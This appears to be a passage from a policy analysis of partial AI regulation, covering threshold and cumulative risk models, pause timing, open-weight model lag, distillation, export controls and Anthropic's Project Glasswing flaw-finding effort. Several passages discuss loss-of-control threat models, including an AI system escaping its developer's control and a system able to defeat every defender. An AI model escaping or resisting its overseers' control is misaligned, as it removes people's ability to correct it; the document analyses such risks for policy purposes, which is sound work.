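Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 48 months of progress at the leaders' pace. Without a rule, the leaders cover half that distance in two years, so the chance that somebody has crossed the threshold is 50%. If a rule holds the leaders back and developers six months behind set the pace, the chance is 37.5%. Each month of progress prevented lowers the chance by about two percentage points. If the threshold were known to lie at month 12, the chance of a crossing within two years would be 100% with or without the rule.

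Climate economists treat tipping points in much the same way. In *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (2023), the jump in damages can come anywhere between 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming. In *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (2019), the chance of tipping in each period is 1 − e^(−hazard × warming above one degree). Tipping is abrupt, but its probability rises smoothly with warming, so avoiding any fraction of a degree has some value.

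The expected risk changes smoothly, but the event itself would still be sudden. Ord told Fitch that humanity learns well by trial and error but cannot learn that way from a catastrophe it doesn't survive. A cumulative risk usually produces smaller accidents, from which regulators can learn whether a rule is working. A threshold risk may produce none, so an uneventful year under a partial regime would be weak evidence that the regime works. If progress continues, somebody will eventually cross the threshold, so the 12.5 points gained over two years come from delay and last only if people use the time.

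### Why slowing down can add danger

In the cumulative case, the rule made the leaders more careful. A rule that stretched the same 24 months of progress over 36 without making anyone more careful would raise H from 0.96 to 1.44. By the time the world reached the same level of capability, the risk would be 76% instead of 62%, because people would have lived with the dangerous models for a year longer.

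*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) weighs the risk of running the current AI during a pause against what safety research can achieve in the extra time. The paper models a leading developer moving from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. The paper attributes half the risk to operating the current AI and half to advancing to a stronger one. A pause suspends only the second half, because the current AI stays in use.

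In Gan's model, the value of one month's pause, measured in H, is

value = (rate at which research lowers later hazard) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of standing still)

At the start of the period, this value is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A pause then adds almost no risk, and nearly all the danger is still ahead, three quarters of it in the last three months. From about month 16 the value is negative, because the model in use is already dangerous and little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause at any time only adds exposure.

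In the model, pausing for a year at the very start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. But if stronger AI models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early stops applying to later systems, the best time to start the pause is month 9. This leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once. The timing matters less here than whether the pause happens at all.

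The limit is one year because a rival outside the rule would need about that long to catch up. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to finish within the extra year and to keep the hazard rate below roughly 0.05 a month. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, no rule could do both unless safety research were at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured how productive it is.

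Slowing AI also prolongs dangers that have nothing to do with AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who can have a risky operation now or wait for a better surgeon while the disease goes on. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that obeyed human wishes might prevent most of those deaths. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average remaining life even at a 97% risk of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 is 42.

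For many settings of his model, Bostrom finds it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The longest delays make sense when safety research advances fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless. He adds that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Much of the argument's force comes from counting only people alive today. If future generations also count, a failed launch is far worse and a delay matters far less.

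### Where the main AI risks fall

| Danger | Closest to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Cumulative | Many separate attacks, most of them limited, from which victims can recover |
| Biological misuse | A threshold, then cumulative | Little extra danger until a model supplies the missing skills; after that, each month of access adds some |
| Loss of control | Mixed | Danger from running present models and from training stronger ones |
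| Race to superintelligence | Threshold | The first system that nobody can stop may settle the outcome |

The case for treating cyberattacks as a cumulative risk is partly historical. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they became central to defense because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. The "Black October" flaws fit this pattern so far, since they produced no single decisive moment. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that such transitions cause harm. When malicious programs first spread by themselves across networks, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended today.

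Biological risk is harder to classify. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical know-how as well as information, so society can block an attack at several points after a model has supplied the information. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list biological weapons as a possible case where attack is cheap and defense is infeasible.

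When a danger begins at a threshold and then accumulates, delay lowers the risk by a given date even if nobody uses the extra time to prepare, which is not true of a pure threshold risk. Suppose the hazard rate is zero until a capable model without safeguards is available, and 0.01 a month afterward. If such a model appears at month 12, the risk by month 24 is 11%. If it appears at month 18, the risk is 6%. A partial regime cannot prevent the danger from starting, however, if an uncovered developer reaches the threshold and releases the model.

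The EA Forum entry describes AI as a transition risk. For loss of control, that description omits the danger from models already in use, which is half of what Gan models. The Hugging Face incident supports including it. The world survived that failure of control, so such failures vary in severity, and the danger looks more cumulative at present levels of capability. The incident is much less reassuring about a system strong enough to prevent anyone from correcting it.

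### Small harms and a breaking point

Some risks build up gradually until they cross a threshold. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the familiar "decisive" route, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster. On the "accumulative" route, smaller harms weaken institutions over years until a modest shock makes them collapse. Her example, set in 2040, combines widespread fakery, attacks on power grids, engineered pathogens, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could survive any one of these harms, but each makes it less able to withstand the others.

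When damage builds up over time, regulating only some developers can reduce the risk by more than their share of the damage, provided that society repairs some of it each month. Suppose that leading developers cause three units of damage a month and unregulated developers cause one, that society repairs two, and that it collapses once 48 units have built up. Collapse comes at month 24. A rule that cuts the leaders' damage to two units a month delays collapse to month 48. A rule that cuts it to one prevents collapse, because repair then keeps up with the damage, even if the unregulated developers change nothing. Without any repair, this second rule would only delay collapse from month 12 to month 24. These numbers are invented, and trust in institutions may be much slower to repair than a computer network.

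Crossing a threshold is not always catastrophic. *Quantifying firm-level risks from nature deterioration* (2025), a study of environmental damage, combines gradual harm with tipping points that become more likely as pressure builds. Crossing them raises expected damage by 28.9%, so most of the harm is still gradual and every reduction in pressure helps. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes is irreversible, so where the threshold lies matters far more.

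### A halt for everyone, or resilience

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. They think humanity can probably survive the economic disruption, wars and misuse that advanced AI might bring, but not an AI capable of permanently disempowering people. For that danger, they fully accept the weakest-link objection that a rule fails if it misses anyone. Unlike most people who raise the objection, they conclude that the rule should cover everyone. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that one joined by China might gain perhaps a couple of years.

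The proposed agreement, led by the two countries, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Californian cut-off and a tenth of the European one. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both exceeded the limit, at roughly 4 and 5 × 10^24 operations. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and exceeding that amount could be irreversible. The computing power needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a run at the limit would match one 27 times larger today, so the agreement would also restrict research into better methods.

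Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before AI could automate AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to that point or has partly passed it. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think that restricting some developers delays the spread of capabilities by only months, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely. They favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They would pay experts to find flaws in the systems of hospitals and schools, screen orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, and track access to dangerous materials. They call nonproliferation, the attempt to keep capabilities out of most people's hands, brittle because it relies on a single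 barrier. One breakthrough that made training cheap could break that barrier and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. They also expect governments to seek more and more power as restrictions fail, and cite American attempts in the 1990s to control encryption. Courts and officials later reversed those controls, which might have crippled online commerce.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about misuse, where many defenders can act after a model exists. Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about a system that would defeat every defender. Screening DNA orders would not stop such a system, and a worldwide ban on large training runs is far broader than protecting a school's computers requires. The two sides do disagree about biology, and about whether superintelligence is close enough,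 and hard enough to control, to justify such a broad ban. In response to the argument for resilience, Scher and colleagues say that attackers may get the better tools first even where defense eventually wins, and that at least one new technology is likely to be too dangerous to defend against at all.

Both sides see some value in partial measures. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their agreement in stages, and think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. In the threshold case, six months were worth 15 percentage points with preparation and nothing without it. The spending on resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to restrictions would therefore also make a short restriction worthwhile.

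## How much delay partial coverage buys

In the threshold case, a rule covering only the leaders gained six months because the example assumed the uncovered developers were six months behind. This gap is the *lag*, the time between the leaders reaching a level of capability and others reaching it. The delay a partial regime can achieve depends on how long the lag really is, and on whether the followers would keep up their speed once the leaders stopped.

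### The arithmetic

In that example, the leaders were 12 months from the dangerous level, and stopping them delayed the first crossing by the lag. That delay doesn't depend on how far the leaders had to go. If they had been 24 months away, the first crossing would have moved from month 24 to month 30.

Slowing the leaders can gain as much time as stopping them. At two thirds of their normal speed, they would need 18 months instead of 12 and would arrive at the same time as the outsiders. Slowing them further adds no delay as long as the outsiders keep their own speed.

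The outsiders may lose speed if they depend on the leaders. They have 18 months of progress to make, and if they become a third slower without leaders to learn from, it takes them 27 months. The delay is then 15 months, two and a half times the lag. In general,

delay = (d + L) / s − d

where d is the leaders' distance from the dangerous level in months, L is the lag, and s is the share of their speed that the outsiders keep. When s is 1, the delay is simply L. If the outsiders respond by speeding up, s is above 1, and at 1.5 they cross at month 12 and the rule gains nothing.

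Nobody knows d. Researchers have measured L many times in 2026, and they have only indirect evidence about s.

### Measurements of the lag

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The gap between them is a rough proxy for how far uncovered developers lag behind covered ones, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies to which the rules hardly apply.

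The broadest estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It found that the best open-weight model lagged the best model overall by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. For each day, Epoch found the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag. Because index scores are estimates, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. That test is generous, and a stricter one that requires the open model's own score to be higher gives an average lag of six months.

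Two of the measurements concern hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the tests behind its July estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One set consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The other consists of simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The leading open-weight model in July was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and on the networks it got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled for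 lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't stick to a long plan. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking version of Epoch AI's index to compare GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, with earlier closed ones.

The most recent figures are from December 3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

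| Test | Date in 2026 | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May | Best open-weight model on each day | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks | July | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
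| Artificial Analysis's general index | December 3 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |

The lag under a given rule depends on the most advanced developer the rule leaves out, which may keep its weights private, so these figures don't apply to every possible rule. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's general index when it came out in April, a level that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had reached in February. A rule that bound only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would therefore have produced about two months of delay. Covering Meta too would have produced more, because the next developers were further behind.

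### Why the figures differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on November 4, and the same model was 93 days behind on December 3. A follower falls one day further behind each day until it releases something better, so a figure taken on release day shows the gap at its narrowest, while an average over several months, such as Epoch AI's, does not.

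The subject tested explains less of the variation in lag than the table suggests. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, but the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed one from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in hacking. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 again lagged further in hacking. Raschka puts K3 only 95 days behind on the general index at release, while the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models in hacking.

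Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. CAISI's scores fit this. On a well-known public programming test, GLM-5.2 got 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 got 87%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they got 42% and 61%. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. Easy tests hide the gap altogether, as on one set of school math competition problems where every model that CAISI listed scored at least 97%.

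Evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is also mixed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI's estimate for hacking was six to ten months for open-weight models from early to mid 2025, and has since fallen to four to seven months. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

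In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 partly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could also build complete attacks on its own. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had also tested the model and rated its hacking ability highly. GLM-5.3 gained this skill about four months after Mythos Preview, while its average hacking score remained six to seven months behind. A follower can therefore reach a dangerous level before it catches up in general, and the length of the delay depends on when it reaches that level.

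A regulator cannot rely on the average lag. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. A rule covering only American developers would gain less than a third as much delay if it took effect when the gap was narrowest rather than widest.

### Unreleased models

All these figures compare models that the public can use. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka adds that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. Followers hold models back too, though sometimes only briefly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The lag between what the companies actually have is

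true lag = measured lag + time the leader kept its model private − time the follower did

If a leader waits three months before releasing a model and a follower waits one, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of six. Neither Epoch AI nor Raschka estimates how long the leaders wait.

Whether the true or the measured lag matters depends on the danger. The true lag matters for loss of control, because an AI system can escape its developer's control before anybody outside has used it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Criminals need a model that is available, so the measured lag is closer to what matters for misuse. It still understates the warning time if a leader's unreleased model shows what is coming.

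The measured lag also describes the past. It is the time followers took to reach a level the leaders have already passed, while a rule's effect depends on how long followers will take to reach the next one. Suppose the leaders double their speed, as METR found Anthropic had roughly done, and the followers don't. The leaders would then reach the dangerous level at month 6 instead of month 12, and the followers would still reach it at month 18. The gap at that level would be 12 months, although today's measurements would still show six. Stopping the leaders would delay the danger by 12 months instead of six, but only because the danger would otherwise arrive six months sooner.

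### What sets the followers' speed

The followers have far less computing power than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese company, combined. Followers still stay within months of the frontier, so they must be making up for much of the difference in other ways. The value of a partial regime depends on which of these ways would still work after the leaders slowed down.

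Reaching a given capability takes less computing power every year, so followers can match an old frontier with less computation than the leaders used. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Followers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, two months after releasing that model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Its gains must have come from the later stages of training.

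If the leading companies stopped experimenting, methods that developers already know would keep getting cheaper to use. But Epoch AI argues that companies with the most computing power have made many of the most important discoveries, including the basic design of today's language models, because testing ideas takes so much computing power. Most of the leading companies' computing budget goes to experiments. Without those experiments, costs would probably fall more slowly for everyone, but only after the followers had used up the existing ideas.

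Developers behind the leaders learn from published papers, researchers who change jobs, gossip, and simply knowing that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies followed with similar models within months, some using several times less computation.

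Epoch AI doubts that imitation closes a tenfold gap in computing power. A company that learned every detail of a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Z.ai and MiniMax also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying gave them the answers. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their weights. Slowing the leaders would cut off new demonstrations of what is possible, but followers could still learn from existing ones. A rule that stopped training but let researchers keep publishing would cut off very little of what followers learn from leaders.

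A developer can put many questions to a stronger model and train its own on the answers, which the industry calls *distillation*, although Epoch AI considers the term inaccurate. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. If the researchers were right, Z.ai worked quickly, because GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2.

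Distillation takes a modest amount of data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model takes about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. From patchy evidence, it guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation, but not ten times less. Smaller copies perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy nearly as large scored 62.1%, and a very small one scored 33.8%. To get strong reasoning across many kinds of task, a follower must still build and run its own large-scale trial-and-error training.

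Distillation depends on the leaders more directly than the followers' other methods do, because a model's answers can teach little that the model cannot do. If the leaders stopped improving, followers could still copy them up to that point, but would then have to advance without them. The 27-month figure in the first example is based on followers slowing at once. If they instead keep their full speed for the six months it takes to catch up and then slow by a third, they cross the dangerous level at month 24, and the delay is 12 months instead of 15.

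Distillation depends more on which models the leaders release than on which they train. If a rule halted training but left the best models on sale, followers could still train on those models' answers, whereas keeping new models off the market would cut followers off from them even if the leaders continued to build. The export controls behind Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came close to keeping those models off the market. According to Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department required a license on June 12 to give any foreign person access to the two models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. That was an expensive way to stop copying, since the leaders earn their money by selling access.

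A follower that stole a leader's weights would eliminate its lag at once. In the first example, a follower that stole the leaders' latest model at the start and kept its normal speed would cross the dangerous level at month 12, when the leaders would have crossed it without the rule, so the rule would cause no delay. If the follower lost a third of its speed, it would cross at month 18. Slowing the leaders limits theft only by ensuring that a thief gets nothing better than their last model, so any slowdown has to come with protection for the weights. The published lags are a poor guide to this danger, because a thief has no reason to enter a stolen model in a benchmark.

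Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese chipmakers are behind. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power is what holds Chinese laboratories back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its account is not neutral, but Epoch AI also regards computing power as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

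Export controls reduce the followers' supply of chips, which slowing the leaders does not do, and they let a government hold back developers that it cannot otherwise regulate. A partial regime that includes export controls can therefore affect s as well as stop the leaders. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, but it is much less sure about later years. Chinese companies can also get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services abroad.

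Access to chips cannot explain the whole lag. Amazon, which runs some of the world's largest data centers, published an open-weight model that was almost three months further behind than Moonshot's. A company's priorities matter as well as its budget. Meta once argued for open models on principle, then moved its next generation toward closed ones, while Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success.

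Controls also do much more to stop a developer from training a dangerous model than to stop anyone from using one. Epoch AI spent only about $1,000 per version to attack six versions of Firefox with GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Once that happens, limits on data-center chip sales would not keep the capability from anyone. Khawam therefore argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

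### How much the followers' dependence could add

None of these sources measures how fast the followers would move without leaders to learn from, so the one-third loss of speed is an assumption. Its effect also depends on when the leaders stop. In the next table, the lag is six months, and followers keep their full speed until they reach the point where the leaders stopped.

| Leaders' distance from the dangerous level when they stop | Delay if followers keep their speed | Delay if they then lose a third | Delay if they then lose half |
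|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |

Each extra month of lag adds exactly one month to every delay figure. If the leaders stop just short of the danger, the followers' dependence on them adds very little, because the followers have only a short distance to cover alone. A partial regime gains far more time if the leaders stop early and the followers really do depend on them.

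Epoch AI's guess about distillation allows a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose that distillation saves a follower two thirds of the computation it needs, and that the computation needed for any given capability falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. A follower with a fixed amount of computing power that lost this saving would reach the dangerous level a year later. If its computing power doubled every year, the setback would shrink to about seven months. Adding a lag of six months gives a total delay of roughly 13 to 18 months. This estimate is probably too high if distillation accounts for part of the yearly fall in required computation, because some of the saving would then be counted twice. It is too low if the followers also miss the leaders' research. It also assumes that the followers don't react by spending more.

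## What defenders can do with a head start

Delay makes nobody safer unless somebody uses it. In the threshold case, six months lowered the risk only because defenders prepared. Holding the leaders back is one way to give them time. A leader can also reach the dangerous skill first and help defenders before the followers arrive, which works in five steps:

1. A leading developer trains a model with a dangerous skill, such as finding security flaws that human experts have missed.
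2. The developer tests the model and notices the skill.
3. It keeps the model private or limits access to a few trusted users.
4. It warns the people who would have to withstand an attack, and may let them use the model to prepare.
5. They repair what they can before an uncovered developer offers the same skill to everybody.

The leaders control steps 2 to 4, so a rule that binds only them can require testing, restraint and warnings. The last step depends on the defenders and the length of the lag.

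### The adaptation buffer

Leading developers tend to reach new skills first because they spend the most on computing power. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that as training gets cheaper, small developers can train models that only the largest could afford before, while the largest use the savings to train stronger ones. Skills such as hacking or social manipulation therefore probably appear first in the models of a few big spenders and spread as they get cheaper. The paper concludes that these companies' decisions deserve particular scrutiny, and that commercial incentives may not lead them to address the most severe risks.

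The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the *adaptation buffer*. She agrees with advocates of strict controls that advanced AI could help terrorists and that one successful attack could be catastrophic, but she disagrees that the answer is to keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely. A rule that targets a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, rather than the frontier, gets harder to enforce every year because the capability gets cheaper to build. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

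She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open release, which moves the buffer's end later. They can also forecast dangerous skills sooner, for instance by running trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons, which moves its start earlier. Rules that cover only some developers can do both.

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against an AI system that escapes control, because societies have long experience with new tools reaching people with bad intentions but none with machines more capable than themselves. This limit matters less here than it might seem, because the weakest-link objection is strongest for misuse, and the buffer is the best reply to it there.

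The wider idea of adapting society to AI comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They describe a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Rules for developers act on the first two links. Adaptation acts on the other three, and the paper has a name for each kind:

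- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly.
- Defense makes the use less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage after it succeeds.

In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal documents. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' names and addresses hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot tell which ones to trust.

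Once a company has repaired a flaw in its software, attackers can't exploit that flaw with any model, including models from unregulated developers. Regulating only some developers can therefore reduce the risk from those the rules cannot reach, if it gives defenders time to adapt.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best test of the idea so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic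 expected less careful developers to have models with the same skill soon.

Although no law required it to, Anthropic gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The project's partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

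In about six weeks, the roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

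Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 as real flaws, but only 62.4% as serious.

Repairs came much more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of 97 that they had patched, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. Many were also overloaded, partly by worthless AI-generated reports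 from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November, Anthropic (2026) could report many more patches, but the backlog of unpatched flaws had grown too.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

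The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number without a patch tripled. Anthropic says that human checking limits how fast it can report flaws. Once it reports them, patching is the bottleneck.

Not all of the 4,458 are real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. He examined 34, found that 19 described no vulnerability and rated six as low in severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The false alarms took time he could have spent on real flaws, so a leader that warns defenders too freely can waste part of the head start it gives them.

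Companies repairing their own code did far better. In the three weeks after Anthropic began selling a scanning tool to businesses in May, users used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code at once, while volunteers have to learn about a flaw from somebody else and find time to fix it.

### Whether anyone can check the figures

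Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was unimpressed by the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and said that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that something about the data was fishy. He mainly objected that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

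Anthropic's public ledger partly answers the complaint about secrecy. Each of its 7,349 entries contains a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of one finding. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but it would change if any detail were changed, so when Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can check that it matches the earlier entry. Outsiders cannot tell from the ledger whether the unpublished findings are real or serious, and its dates come from Anthropic's own records. They also have no comparable record of what the partners found in their own products.

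Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. The British government reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, and wrote to Anthropic that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", as reported in techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Neither result fully addresses Schneier's point, because he was writing about finding flaws and the benchmarks mostly measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack. But the ability to build attacks matters at least as much as the ability to find flaws in determining how long the buffer lasts.

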